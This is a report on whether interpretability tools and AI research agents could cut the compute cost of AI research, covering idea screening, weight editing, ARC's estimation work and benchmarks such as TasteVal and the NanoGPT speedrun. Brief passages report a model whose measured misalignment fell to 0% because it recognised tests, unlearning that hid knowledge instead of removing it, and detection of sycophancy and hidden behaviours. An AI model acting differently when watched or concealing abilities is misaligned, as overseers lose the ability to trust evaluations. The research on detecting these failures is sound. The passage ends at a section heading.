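Nobody appears to have published the full argument, but parts of it have appeared separately. *The AI research experimentation problem*, by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, argues that faster progress requires better experiments, not more ideas or code. Based on conversations with researchers and engineers, it lists diagnosing failures and extrapolating from small runs among the problems to solve. *You and your research agent*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, predicts "scaling laws" for interpretability, meaning that researchers will soon be able to use compute to predictably get models that are easier to interpret and control. If both are right, a company could use a little compute to understand its small models and save a lot of compute on large ones. Neither company is neutral, since Goodfire sells interpretability and Amplify invests in startups.

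Researchers at AI companies have given reasons to want such a tool without proposing it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, said in a September 2026 podcast discussion of recursive self-improvement that research still gets stuck where models have poor judgment or can't check themselves well enough (Patel, 2026). As a result, he said, a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make the person 100 times as productive. A better check on each experiment would help with this, whether or not it came from interpretability.

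Beren Millidge described as unlikely a future in which AI excels at everything people turn into a benchmark but still falls short in the real world. A way to test ideas without relying on benchmark scores would be especially valuable in that case. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, said a lot depends on how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip. If they are already close, cheaper tests would mostly confirm that few good ideas remain.

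The main objection is that some information may exist only in large models. The forum post *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* quotes an older interview with Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher who thought more compute would lead directly to progress. Douglas said companies need to keep training big models partly because "you get information there that you don't get otherwise." An interpretability tool can't find an ability that a small model lacks entirely. At most, it could find simpler mechanisms from which the ability later develops, and researchers would have to know what those look like.

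### How accurate the check has to be

In the invented screening example, 8 good ideas and 49.5 bad ones pass the small experiments, and each good idea found costs 7.3 units, where 1 unit is the cost of a full test. Suppose an interpretability tool then examines the small models behind these 57.5 ideas, and that this check costs almost nothing, removes 80% of the bad ideas and keeps all the good ones. Only the 8 good ideas and 9.9 bad ones go on to full tests, so the total cost falls from 58.5 units to 18.9, or about 2.4 per good idea.

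Let c be the cost of checking one idea, f the share of false positives the check removes, and g the share of good ideas it wrongly rejects. The cost per good idea is then:

[1 + 57.5c + 8(1 − g) + 49.5(1 − f)] / [8(1 − g)]

| Cost of one check | False positives removed | Good ideas lost | Good ideas found | Cost per good idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 0% | 8 | 7.3 |
| 0 | 30% | 0% | 8 | 5.5 |
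| 0 | 80% | 0% | 8 | 2.4 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 0% | 8 | 3.1 |
| 0 | 80% | 50% | 4 | 3.7 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4 | 7.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 8 | 1.1 |

Even an expensive check can reduce the total cost of testing. If it loses no good ideas, it does so as long as c is below 0.86f, where c is the cost of the check as a fraction of a full test's and f is the fraction of false positives it removes. A check that removes 80% of false positives could therefore cost up to 69% as much as a full test. The check's ability to tell good ideas from bad ones matters much more than its cost, because even a free check saves nothing if it rejects half of each.

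The loss from rejecting good ideas is harder to estimate. A check that removes 80% of false positives and half of the good ideas lowers the cost per good idea found to 3.7, but the company finds only four and needs another thousand proposals to find four more. That may be acceptable when AI writes proposals cheaply, but it would not be if one of the rejected ideas was as valuable as the transformer.

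The same check saves more when the small experiments are less accurate. At the 80% accuracy used in the earlier table, 36% of bad ideas pass and each good idea takes 46 units to find. Removing 80% of the false positives would cut the 46 units to about 10.

Even a perfect check can't reduce the cost below 1.1 units in the original example, because the company still has to run full tests on the good ideas. The saving also happens only once. If full tests have to grow as fast as frontier training runs, about fourfold a year, their rising cost cancels a threefold saving in about ten months. The tools would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from relatively smaller ones to permanently remove the bottleneck in Whitfill and Wu's model.

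### Signals inside a model during training

Stopping a run early could save compute if something inside the model shows where it is heading. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* gives preliminary evidence that this can work for a model's behavior. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a small dataset that encouraged a trait, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and separately on one that encouraged its opposite. Subtracting one set of weight changes from the other gave a direction in weight space. Measuring how far another training run moves the weights along such a direction can reveal that a worrisome trait is emerging, without anyone having to find prompts that trigger it.

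This check needs only two small fine-tuning runs to set up, but someone has to know which trait to look for and be able to produce it on demand. That is possible for sycophancy, but a company that could produce a new reasoning ability with a small fine-tuning run wouldn't need to search for ideas that produce it.

Looking inside finished models has already overturned some test results. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes one case. When Anthropic ran its usual tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misalignment unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted the internal direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

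*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes another example, involving methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The methods lowered scores on a test of this knowledge, but most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who looked only at the scores would have judged these methods successful. A second check needs to catch false positives like these, although this example concerns safety, not whether a training method will work at scale.

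Shone and Dunlap also compared fine-tuned models with their original versions, neuron by neuron. They found that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons learned in pretraining, and the comparison helped them find behaviors that other researchers had hidden in the models. The method works because a fine-tuned model starts from the original's weights, so each neuron has a counterpart. Neurons don't match up this way between two models trained from scratch, one with a new idea and one without. The method is therefore better suited to post-training, where Morrison and colleagues found that development took more than 91% of the chip time in every stage.

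### Choosing data by its effect on the model

Tracing a model's behavior back to its training data could make choosing data cheaper, because a company wouldn't have to train a model on every mix. Researchers can estimate how a little more training on a document would change the loss on some test text. They do this by calculating the term a in Wang and colleagues' formula, which measures how well the direction of a training step matches the direction that lowers the test loss. Dataset rankings by this term stay stable as models grow, which is indirect evidence for the approach. But an estimate based on one step leaves out much of what happens in a long training run, such as the effects of repeating data, which Wang and Kanamori found to depend on model size.

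A short training run may make it easier to see what a dataset teaches a model. Shone and Dunlap included models with subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to it. Filtering by content would miss such data, but comparing neurons before and after training can help reveal the effect. This comparison could stop a company from scaling up a bad dataset, but it doesn't show which of two good datasets will be better for a frontier model.

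### Estimating a network's output without running it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is trying to predict a neural network's behavior from its weights alone. Researchers normally estimate this behavior by running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. In *Competing with sampling*, Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025) set the goal of outperforming random sampling. Their matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, given suitable advice about a network's structure, an estimate based on that structure can always be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same compute.

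For example, suppose the input to a single artificial neuron follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the neuron outputs the input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Averaging its outputs on 10,000 random inputs would typically give an answer off by about 0.006, while the formula requires no sampling.

Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, extends this to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks made of layers of such neurons. The method passes statistics about the neurons' values, such as means and variances, from layer to layer instead of individual inputs. For a network with n neurons per layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while ARC's best algorithm takes time proportional to at most n/ε². In networks with 256 neurons per layer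 and four hidden layers, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the FLOP.

The advantage can be even larger for rare events. A million random inputs will probably miss something that happens once in 100 million cases. With similar compute, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated such probabilities to within 30%.

These networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC plans to start there and adapt the estimates at each step of training, which Hilton expects to be much more difficult. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes how ARC hopes this will work. Researchers would watch training for new structure, use it to improve the estimate of the model's behavior, and then train the model to do better on that estimate. ARC wants to use this process to prevent catastrophic failures that never appear in testing.

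Even on random networks, ARC's methods break down as the networks get deeper, so in June 2026 it opened a contest with at least $100,000 in prizes (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Contestants submit an algorithm that estimates a random network's average output with limited compute, and they may use AI as much as they like. The contest started with networks of eight hidden layers. ARC is partly testing whether AI can make progress when given a clear numerical goal. If it can, AI might help build the tools that make AI research cheaper.

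An AI model has already disproved one of ARC's conjectures, that structural estimates could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports that several kinds of problem allow this speedup, but that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim. ARC's original conjecture, that structural estimates can at least match sampling, is still open.

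The larger problem for a company that wants to save compute is that this method speeds up a step that uses little of it. Suppose the company trains a model on 10 billion tokens and tests it on 10 million. Training takes about three times as many FLOP per token as testing, so it uses about 3,000 times as much compute in total, and eliminating the test's compute would save almost nothing.

The savings could be larger in reinforcement learning, where the model writes many long attempts. An estimate of how often the model would succeed could replace some of these attempts, but only if the method worked on a whole language model. Structural estimates could also replace ordinary training. Hilton tried this by training a small network to imitate a larger one, using estimates instead of sampled inputs, and it worked but did not outperform ordinary training.

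### Reading and editing weights directly

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to improve the math performance of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open language model, without training it further. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The small model had been getting stuck in loops, repeating the same lines until it ran out of space. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructs the repair from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran them through the model and found the average difference in internal activity, a direction u that the model moves in when it loops. Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed vector w to the model's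 internal activity, in an amount that depends on how active the neuron is. Astra changed these vectors according to:

w → w − α(u·w)u

At α = 1, the neuron no longer pushes the model toward looping. At α = 6, a push of +a becomes −5a, so the neuron pushes the model away from looping. Astra applied this stronger edit to 64 neurons in each of two layers. Accuracy on practice problems rose from about 9% to 55%. Editing along a random direction gave an accuracy of only 12.5%.

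The work took about ten hours, with a limit of 50 batched runs of the small model. Finding the direction took 15 minutes, while deciding which neurons to edit and how strongly took about eight hours. Barry showed that this search was close to a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem. In about a minute, a solver can find the smallest edit that pushes looping text away from u while hardly affecting productive text. Barry compared the results on two math tests (GSM8K and MATH-500) and one test of instruction following (IFEval).

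| Version of the model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Edited by Astra | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | about 130,000 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | about 16,300 |
| Linear program with a direction found by simple rules | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | about 16,300 |

The method in the last row used only a detector of repeated text, with no language model, and did almost as well. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, similarly argues that a smart human researcher could have done everything Astra did. This makes the result a more encouraging sign of low cost, though less impressive as evidence of superhuman ability.

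The edit removed an obstacle but didn't add mathematical ability. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra raised the MATH-500 score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, also points out that Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once per budget. With a budget of 25 runs of the small model instead of 50, the edited version scored just 14.1%, so it is unclear how reliably Astra would succeed again.

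The case does show how small experiments can lead researchers to reject good ideas. A company that judged Qwen's training data by the original score of 7.9% would have concluded that the data was poor for math. The repair would have shown that the model had learned much more than the score indicated. But the company could have suspected this without looking inside the model, because a cheap check of the outputs would have shown that 93% of the answers had hit the length limit.

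Takehi and colleagues also ran a harder experiment, closer to what screening requires, in which they gave Astra two models and asked which was sycophantic. It failed all four times when it had only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns on texts it chose, it picked correctly for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight. Astra was better at recognizing what simple networks had learned to do, such as which of four games a network played. Willison (2026) got an open model to do this too, in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. But the networks' inputs had labels such as "agent" and "moving objects," which made the task much easier.

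Writing weights directly could also save compute by replacing some training. Astra wrote a network that scored 517 points in a simplified version of Breakout, compared with 25 for a network trained for 500 million steps. Astra worked out a strategy, moving the paddle to where the ball would land, and translated it into weights. This is useful when someone can write down the solution, but nobody can do that for most of what a language model learns.

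In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write*, Kim had an AI write a program that fills tables with statistics from a large body of text. The tables make up 97% of the language model's stored data, and ordinary training produces the rest. The model had a perplexity of 46.4, compared with 52.1 for a model with an equally large trained network but no tables. Making the network about 1.5 times larger would give a similar gain. However, the trained part has only 103 million parameters, and the tables add about 8 gigabytes of storage. Like any new architecture, the design would need larger runs to show whether its advantage persists.

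*Constructive Circuit Amplification* describes a training method that finds the parts of a model responsible for math reasoning and updates only those. Earlier studies suggested that fine-tuning often works by strengthening mechanisms a model already has. If that is generally true, researchers could check before training whether a model has the mechanisms that a post-training idea would strengthen.

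### How well researchers understand trained networks

Google DeepMind's experience suggests that a clearer picture of a network may not be useful. Its interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, additional networks meant to break down a model's internal activity into a small number of understandable features. The team made these breakdowns more accurate but found it hard to tell how useful the improvement was.

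The researchers often got poor results on practical tasks. They had predicted that a classifier built on the features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Attempts to remove knowledge from models were similarly disappointing, although the method did help them discover unexpected things. Nanda and colleagues concluded that they should measure progress on tasks with objective results, and turned away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. They don't rule out that the more ambitious goal could eventually succeed.

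Researchers can't fully explain even tiny trained networks by ARC's standard. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and after substantial effort ARC can't fully explain one with 432. Hilton would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate that network's accuracy from its weights as well as random sampling does. The smallest language models in Magnusson and colleagues' tests of training data were about 9,000 times as large as the 432-parameter network.

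Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in the late 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable, even in models with trillions of parameters. Researchers had long thought neurons were hard to understand because each one seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but Cammarata attributes this view largely to a misreading of early evidence. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately, but calls the essay a working hypothesis.

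In a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the parts that one model had selected for each token, and the loss rose by just 2.9%. This suggests that a researcher could ignore most neurons at any moment.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or less of the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron contributes the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It seems to mix unrelated concepts if one considers only the topics that activate it, but its output is the same in both cases.

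Larger models may still take more work to interpret. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeats the test of Tigges and colleagues on 23 open models, measuring how many neurons each model needs to keep its loss within the same 2.9% margin. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. AI agents could do much of the interpretation, so the extra work would make it more expensive but not fundamentally prevent it.

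The findings about neurons don't contradict AlgZoo, because they rest on a weaker standard of understanding. A researcher may know what most neurons do without being able to calculate how well they work together. To screen ideas, a company needs a level of understanding between these two. It must know whether one network will do better than another after both are scaled up, but it doesn't need a full explanation of either.

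Descriptions of neurons are probably too coarse for most such comparisons. A 1.2-fold gain in training efficiency lowers the loss so little that it could come from tiny changes to a huge number of neurons whose functions stay the same. The descriptions seem more likely to help when an idea has a distinct effect, such as making a model loop or suppress knowledge instead of forgetting it.

Neurons have a practical advantage over sparse autoencoders for this purpose because using them doesn't require training an additional network for each model tested. In Shone and Dunlap's experiments, steering models through neurons worked about as well as using trained methods. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labeled examples, but better than a keyword search.

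### Testing the tools on known results

Researchers could measure whether interpretability improves screening by testing it on experiments whose outcomes they already know. Magnusson and colleagues' 25 text collections would be an obvious place to start, but Patel and colleagues' scoring method already ranks more than 85% of the pairs correctly at very little cost. Many of its errors may be on near-ties, so an interpretability tool would have little room to do better.

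Rank reversals would be a more useful test. For example, repeating the data more might help a small model but hurt a larger one. A useful tool would find evidence inside the small model that the advantage wouldn't last, perhaps signs that the model was starting to memorize the text. It would also have to avoid flagging advantages that did last.

No published study appears to have measured how much compute interpretability would save at frontier scale. An AI company that had kept its small models could measure this without any new large runs. It would apply the tool to ideas that had passed the small experiments, then count how many of the later failures the tool rejected and how many of the successes it kept. The company would need a long record, because successes are rare. Even if the tool kept all eight good ideas in the invented example, it could still be rejecting up to 31% of good ideas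 in general, at 95% confidence.

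## AI agents doing research on a fixed budget

A company could also save compute by choosing better experiments. In 2026, two research groups measured how much AI agents achieve with a fixed amount of compute or money, and their results seem to conflict. In one test, the best model matched expert researchers while using less than half the compute. In the other, agents beat people at first but stopped being worth the money after a few thousand dollars.

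### Measuring judgment by the compute it saves

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results. It has eight research tasks on subjects such as choosing pretraining data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that solutions can't end up in training data, but they published one they decided not to use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages, and a fixed program trains a model with 33.5 million parameters on the selection. The score is the trained model's loss on cleaner text.

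The model under test describes each experiment in words, and a coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 chip, and reports back. This separates the model's judgment from its coding skill. Each run gets 40 hours of chip time, which costs about $100. At 25% utilization, that is about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra's training is 26 million times as much.

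For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same chip time and coding agent as the models but no AI help in designing experiments. The best attempt on each task became the human baseline, which is a demanding standard because the models' results are averages over six runs per task.

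To compare two runs, Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of the weaker run and find out how soon the stronger run reached it:

compute multiplier = expert's chip hours / model's chip hours

The weaker run counts as having used all 40 hours. If a model reaches the expert's final score after 20 hours, its multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reaches the model's final score after 10 hours, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. Once a model beats the expert, this ratio doesn't depend on how far ahead it finishes, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and convert the results into human units.

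They also compare final scores, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1. The table shows both measures for some of the models.

| Model | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

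The multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. The 95% interval for Opus 5.5's multiplier is 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results vary widely between tasks. The recent doubling time is somewhat more certain, with an interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months.

Final scores have improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because extra compute adds little to the score late in a run. As an invented example, suppose each doubling of compute adds 0.1 to the score and a model stays 0.12 ahead of the expert throughout. The model then reaches the expert's final score with 1.2 fewer doublings of compute, which is a multiplier of 2.3. So Opus 5.5 may be only slightly better than the experts at research, since a slight advantage can save a lot of compute.

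The tasks also come with a fast, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop is not statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the model, because the experts could see their scores.

### Thinking more to experiment less

TasteVal provides some direct evidence on whether thinking can replace experiments, which σ measures in the growth models. Opus 5.0 had a multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at its highest. The chip and the time limits were the same at every setting, so the gain came from using more inference compute.

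Jaffe and Sherburn then required the model to keep working until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began to predict results and to set conditions for stopping an experiment early. This made it an estimated 1.38 times as compute-efficient, although the 95% interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

The extra thinking cost roughly $140 per run. A 1.38-fold gain saves about 11 of the 40 chip hours, worth about $28, so on one chip the thinking would cost more than it saved. If the same experiments needed 100 chips, the same gain would save about $2,800. Extra thinking is therefore more worthwhile when experiments are expensive, as long as it helps as much with large experiments as with small ones.

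An AI that could predict an experiment's result would not have to run the experiment. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from each experiment's description and the earlier results in the same run. They compared the models with a simple method, which guesses that each score will equal the previous one. The models have closed about half of the gap between that method's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of the gap by October 2030. For now, researchers have to run most experiments to learn the result.

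Jaffe and Sherburn also use their results in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration. Since December 2025, the multiplier on experimental compute has doubled with every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point raises it by about 15%. That is almost exactly the gain per point that the self-improvement loop needs, but it applies only to research spending on experiments.

Whether the loop sustains itself also depends on how much more research a better model can do with the same inference compute. If AI directs all the research and none of the money goes to people, the loop sustains itself over most of Cunningham and colleagues' range for this number. If a third of the money goes to people, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of the range, and not at all when experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The loop would therefore not sustain itself at a company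 that spends a third of its research budget on pay and most of the rest on experiments.

### People and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun

METR (2026) measured budgets in dollars so that it could add together spending on wages, inference and experiments. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and a person would make equal progress on the same problem. The agent would make more progress than the person on a smaller budget, and less on a larger one.

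The problem was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from 45 minutes to under two. At least one idea from the contest works at much larger scale. According to an earlier note by METR (2026), the Muon optimizer, which a contributor invented for the speedrun, was used to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

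METR estimated the cost of human progress by interviewing two leading contributors and asking an AI model to judge the effort behind each record. The contributors had spent 142 hours on six records that together gave a speedup of 9.8%. METR combined the two sources and estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

Six AI models then started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds, with up to $10,000 each. Repeated timings showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were only random variation. Opus 4.8 achieved a real speedup of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave them expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300 respectively. At METR's estimated price, people would achieve a speedup of about 4% for $10,000.

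Experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its setup wasted compute by giving each agent 32 chips around the clock. But cheaper experiments would not have raised the horizon much. Once an agent stops finding improvements, its horizon can't exceed its total speedup times the human price. For Opus 4.8, this limit is about $3,600, so even free experiments would have added only about $300 unless the agent had used the savings to find more improvements.

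The human price matters far more. If a 1% speedup cost people $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would be $14,400. The estimate of $2,500 is probably too low, because it leaves out most of the time people spend thinking about ideas in general. One contributor with 18 records put this time at about 500 hours over a year, or 28 hours per record. The six records took 24 hours on average, so including this time would roughly double the human price and raise Opus 4.8's horizon to about $7,000.

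METR also asked the contest's maintainer to review the agents' changes. The maintainer judged that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads data, but described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

### Why agents level off

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain this pattern by comparing possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach every apple, while an agent picks faster but can reach only the lower ones. If λ is the share of apples within the agent's reach, the share left on the tree is:

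λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can reach.

As an invented example, suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do (r_A = 1 and r_H = 0.1, with spending in thousands of dollars).

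| Spending | Picked by the agent alone | Picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 19% | 10% |
| $3,400 | 29% | 29% |
| $10,000 | 30% | 63% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is $3,400. With another $3,400, the same agent would pick only 1% more of the apples, so two agent runs are worth much less than two people. The company should switch to people after spending about $1,350 on the agent, when the next dollar would buy as much progress from people as from the agent.

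A better model raises λ and makes new improvements reachable, but its progress then levels off too. Progress jumps with each new model instead of speeding up permanently. The loop sustains itself only if each generation finds enough improvements to give the next one a larger gain than it received. That depends on how many fairly easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty suspect that pretraining has few of them, because finding out whether a change works at scale is slow and expensive.

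The model leaves out the cost of experiments, so it alone can't show whether an agent has run out of ideas or can't afford more tests. On the speedrun, the leveling off looks more like a limit on the agents' ability to come up with ideas than a cost limit. One training run takes about 0.2 chip hours and costs less than a dollar, and the agents had far more chips than the human contributors, who did much of their work on a single chip. One contributor told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

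### Newer models on a similar contest

The newest models in METR's test were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The AI company Prime Intellect has since tested stronger models on another version of the speedrun, which counts training steps instead of seconds and focuses on the optimizer. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs by 18 models, each with eight H200 chips and no internet access. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human claim was 2,600.

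Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap. Opus 5 closed 54%, Opus 4.8 closed 39% and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Fable 5 also kept improving for longer than one might expect from the apple-picking model. It had closed 41% of the gap after one day and 82% after almost nine. If its chips were never idle, that run used about 1,700 chip hours, which would cost roughly $4,000 at $2.50 an hour.

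These results don't give an expenditure horizon, because nobody has estimated what the same progress would cost in human labor on this version. The task was also easier than advancing the record. The agents knew that a better method existed, and the changes that worked resembled ones already in the literature. An earlier Prime Intellect experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), did beat a human record, but two agents used about 14,000 chip hours, worth around $35,000. The better one cut the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2%.

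The newer experiment supports the idea that judgment saves compute. The best models stayed ahead even when Prime Intellect compared runs after the same number of experiments. Most models had similar ideas, but weaker ones often rejected them after a single noisy run or because their own code had crashed. Stronger models repeated tests with borderline results and retried failed ideas after other parts of the method had changed.

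### Choosing what to try next

Agents in the speedrun and TasteVal work toward a goal somebody else has chosen. Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, which used real sessions from early 2026, comes closer to ordinary research. When the researcher had taken a detour, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. The models did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

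A company that let the AI make every decision wouldn't know in advance which of the researcher's own decisions would have been detours. The AI did better than the researcher in 64% of cases where the researcher took a detour and 20% of cases where they didn't. If a share d of the researcher's decisions were detours, the AI would do better in 0.64d + 0.20(1 − d) of all cases, which is more than half only if d is above 68%. Few researchers are likely to take detours that often. The AI could still be useful as a second opinion, especially when a session seems stuck. Nobody carried out the AI's suggestions, so the comparison doesn't show how much compute they would have saved.

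Models also seem weaker at choosing between whole projects. In *TASTE*, an Anthropic benchmark unrelated to TasteVal, they did worse than human researchers at picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. *TASTE* has only 92 pairs, and Anthropic estimates that people agree with its answers 77% of the time. The benchmark measures agreement with experts' opinions, which may not match how well the projects would turn out.

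### Why the two tests disagree

The disagreement is partly due to TasteVal including newer models. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test, had a compute multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, compared with 2.30 for Opus 5.5. In Jaffe and Sherburn's plots of score against spending for four of their tasks, Opus 5.5 consistently did better than the experts for less money, so it had no expenditure horizon within the observed budgets.

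Results also depend on the task. Opus 4.8 did much better in TasteVal than on the speedrun. Its TasteVal runs matched the best experts and cost about $290 each, including chip time, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123 on average, nearly all of it for their pay. On the speedrun, people overtook it at a cost of $3,300.

The most likely reason is that the TasteVal tasks were new, so nobody had made the easy improvements yet. The speedrun's contributors had already set 78 records, a few of them with AI agents. According to METR, a 1% speedup cost about $200 of human labor until around record 19, while contributors were mostly applying known techniques, and $2,500 after that.

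Success in TasteVal also came mostly from known techniques. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions, and it found none with a component new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, and 72% of them combined published components essentially unchanged. An agent can be very efficient at applying known techniques and still run out of ideas on a problem that people have been working on for two years.

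### From one chip to a frontier model

Nobody has shown that the savings in TasteVal would hold at frontier scale. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut the budget from 40 chip hours to 10, Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4. This is encouraging, but it covers only a fourfold range of budgets. Lessons from small models also may not carry over to large ones, so an agent with excellent judgment about small models could still scale up the wrong idea.

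Large experiments also leave less room for trial and error. On the speedrun, an agent can repeat a test eight times for a few dollars, while Microsoft AI's comparison of two data mixes in larger models cost about $12 million. Researchers at that scale have to draw conclusions from very few runs, which current models may be bad at. The strongest experts in TasteVal first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

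If the recent trend did carry over, it would matter more than new chips. A multiplier that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year, while compute at the leading companies has been growing three- to fourfold a year. But the gain from choosing better tests is limited. If one test in ten succeeds today, perfect choices would produce ten times as many successes on the same budget, and any further gain would have to come from better ideas or smaller tests.

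Researchers could test the effect of scale without paying for a frontier run. They could keep TasteVal's total compute the same but require larger experiments, so that an agent could run only five instead of the roughly 24 that Opus 5.5 now proposes. If the agent's advantage over the experts shrank, the savings would probably be smaller at frontier scale, where each experiment takes a much larger share of the budget.

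## Measured acceleration inside AI companies

Agents in TasteVal work on a single chip, so their results don't show whether AI speeds up research on frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which build such models, published some of their data on this in November and December 2026. By some measures, progress has sped up at both companies. But chips, training methods and the use of AI all changed over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much of the speed-up came from AI and how much from higher spending.

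### OpenAI's loss curve

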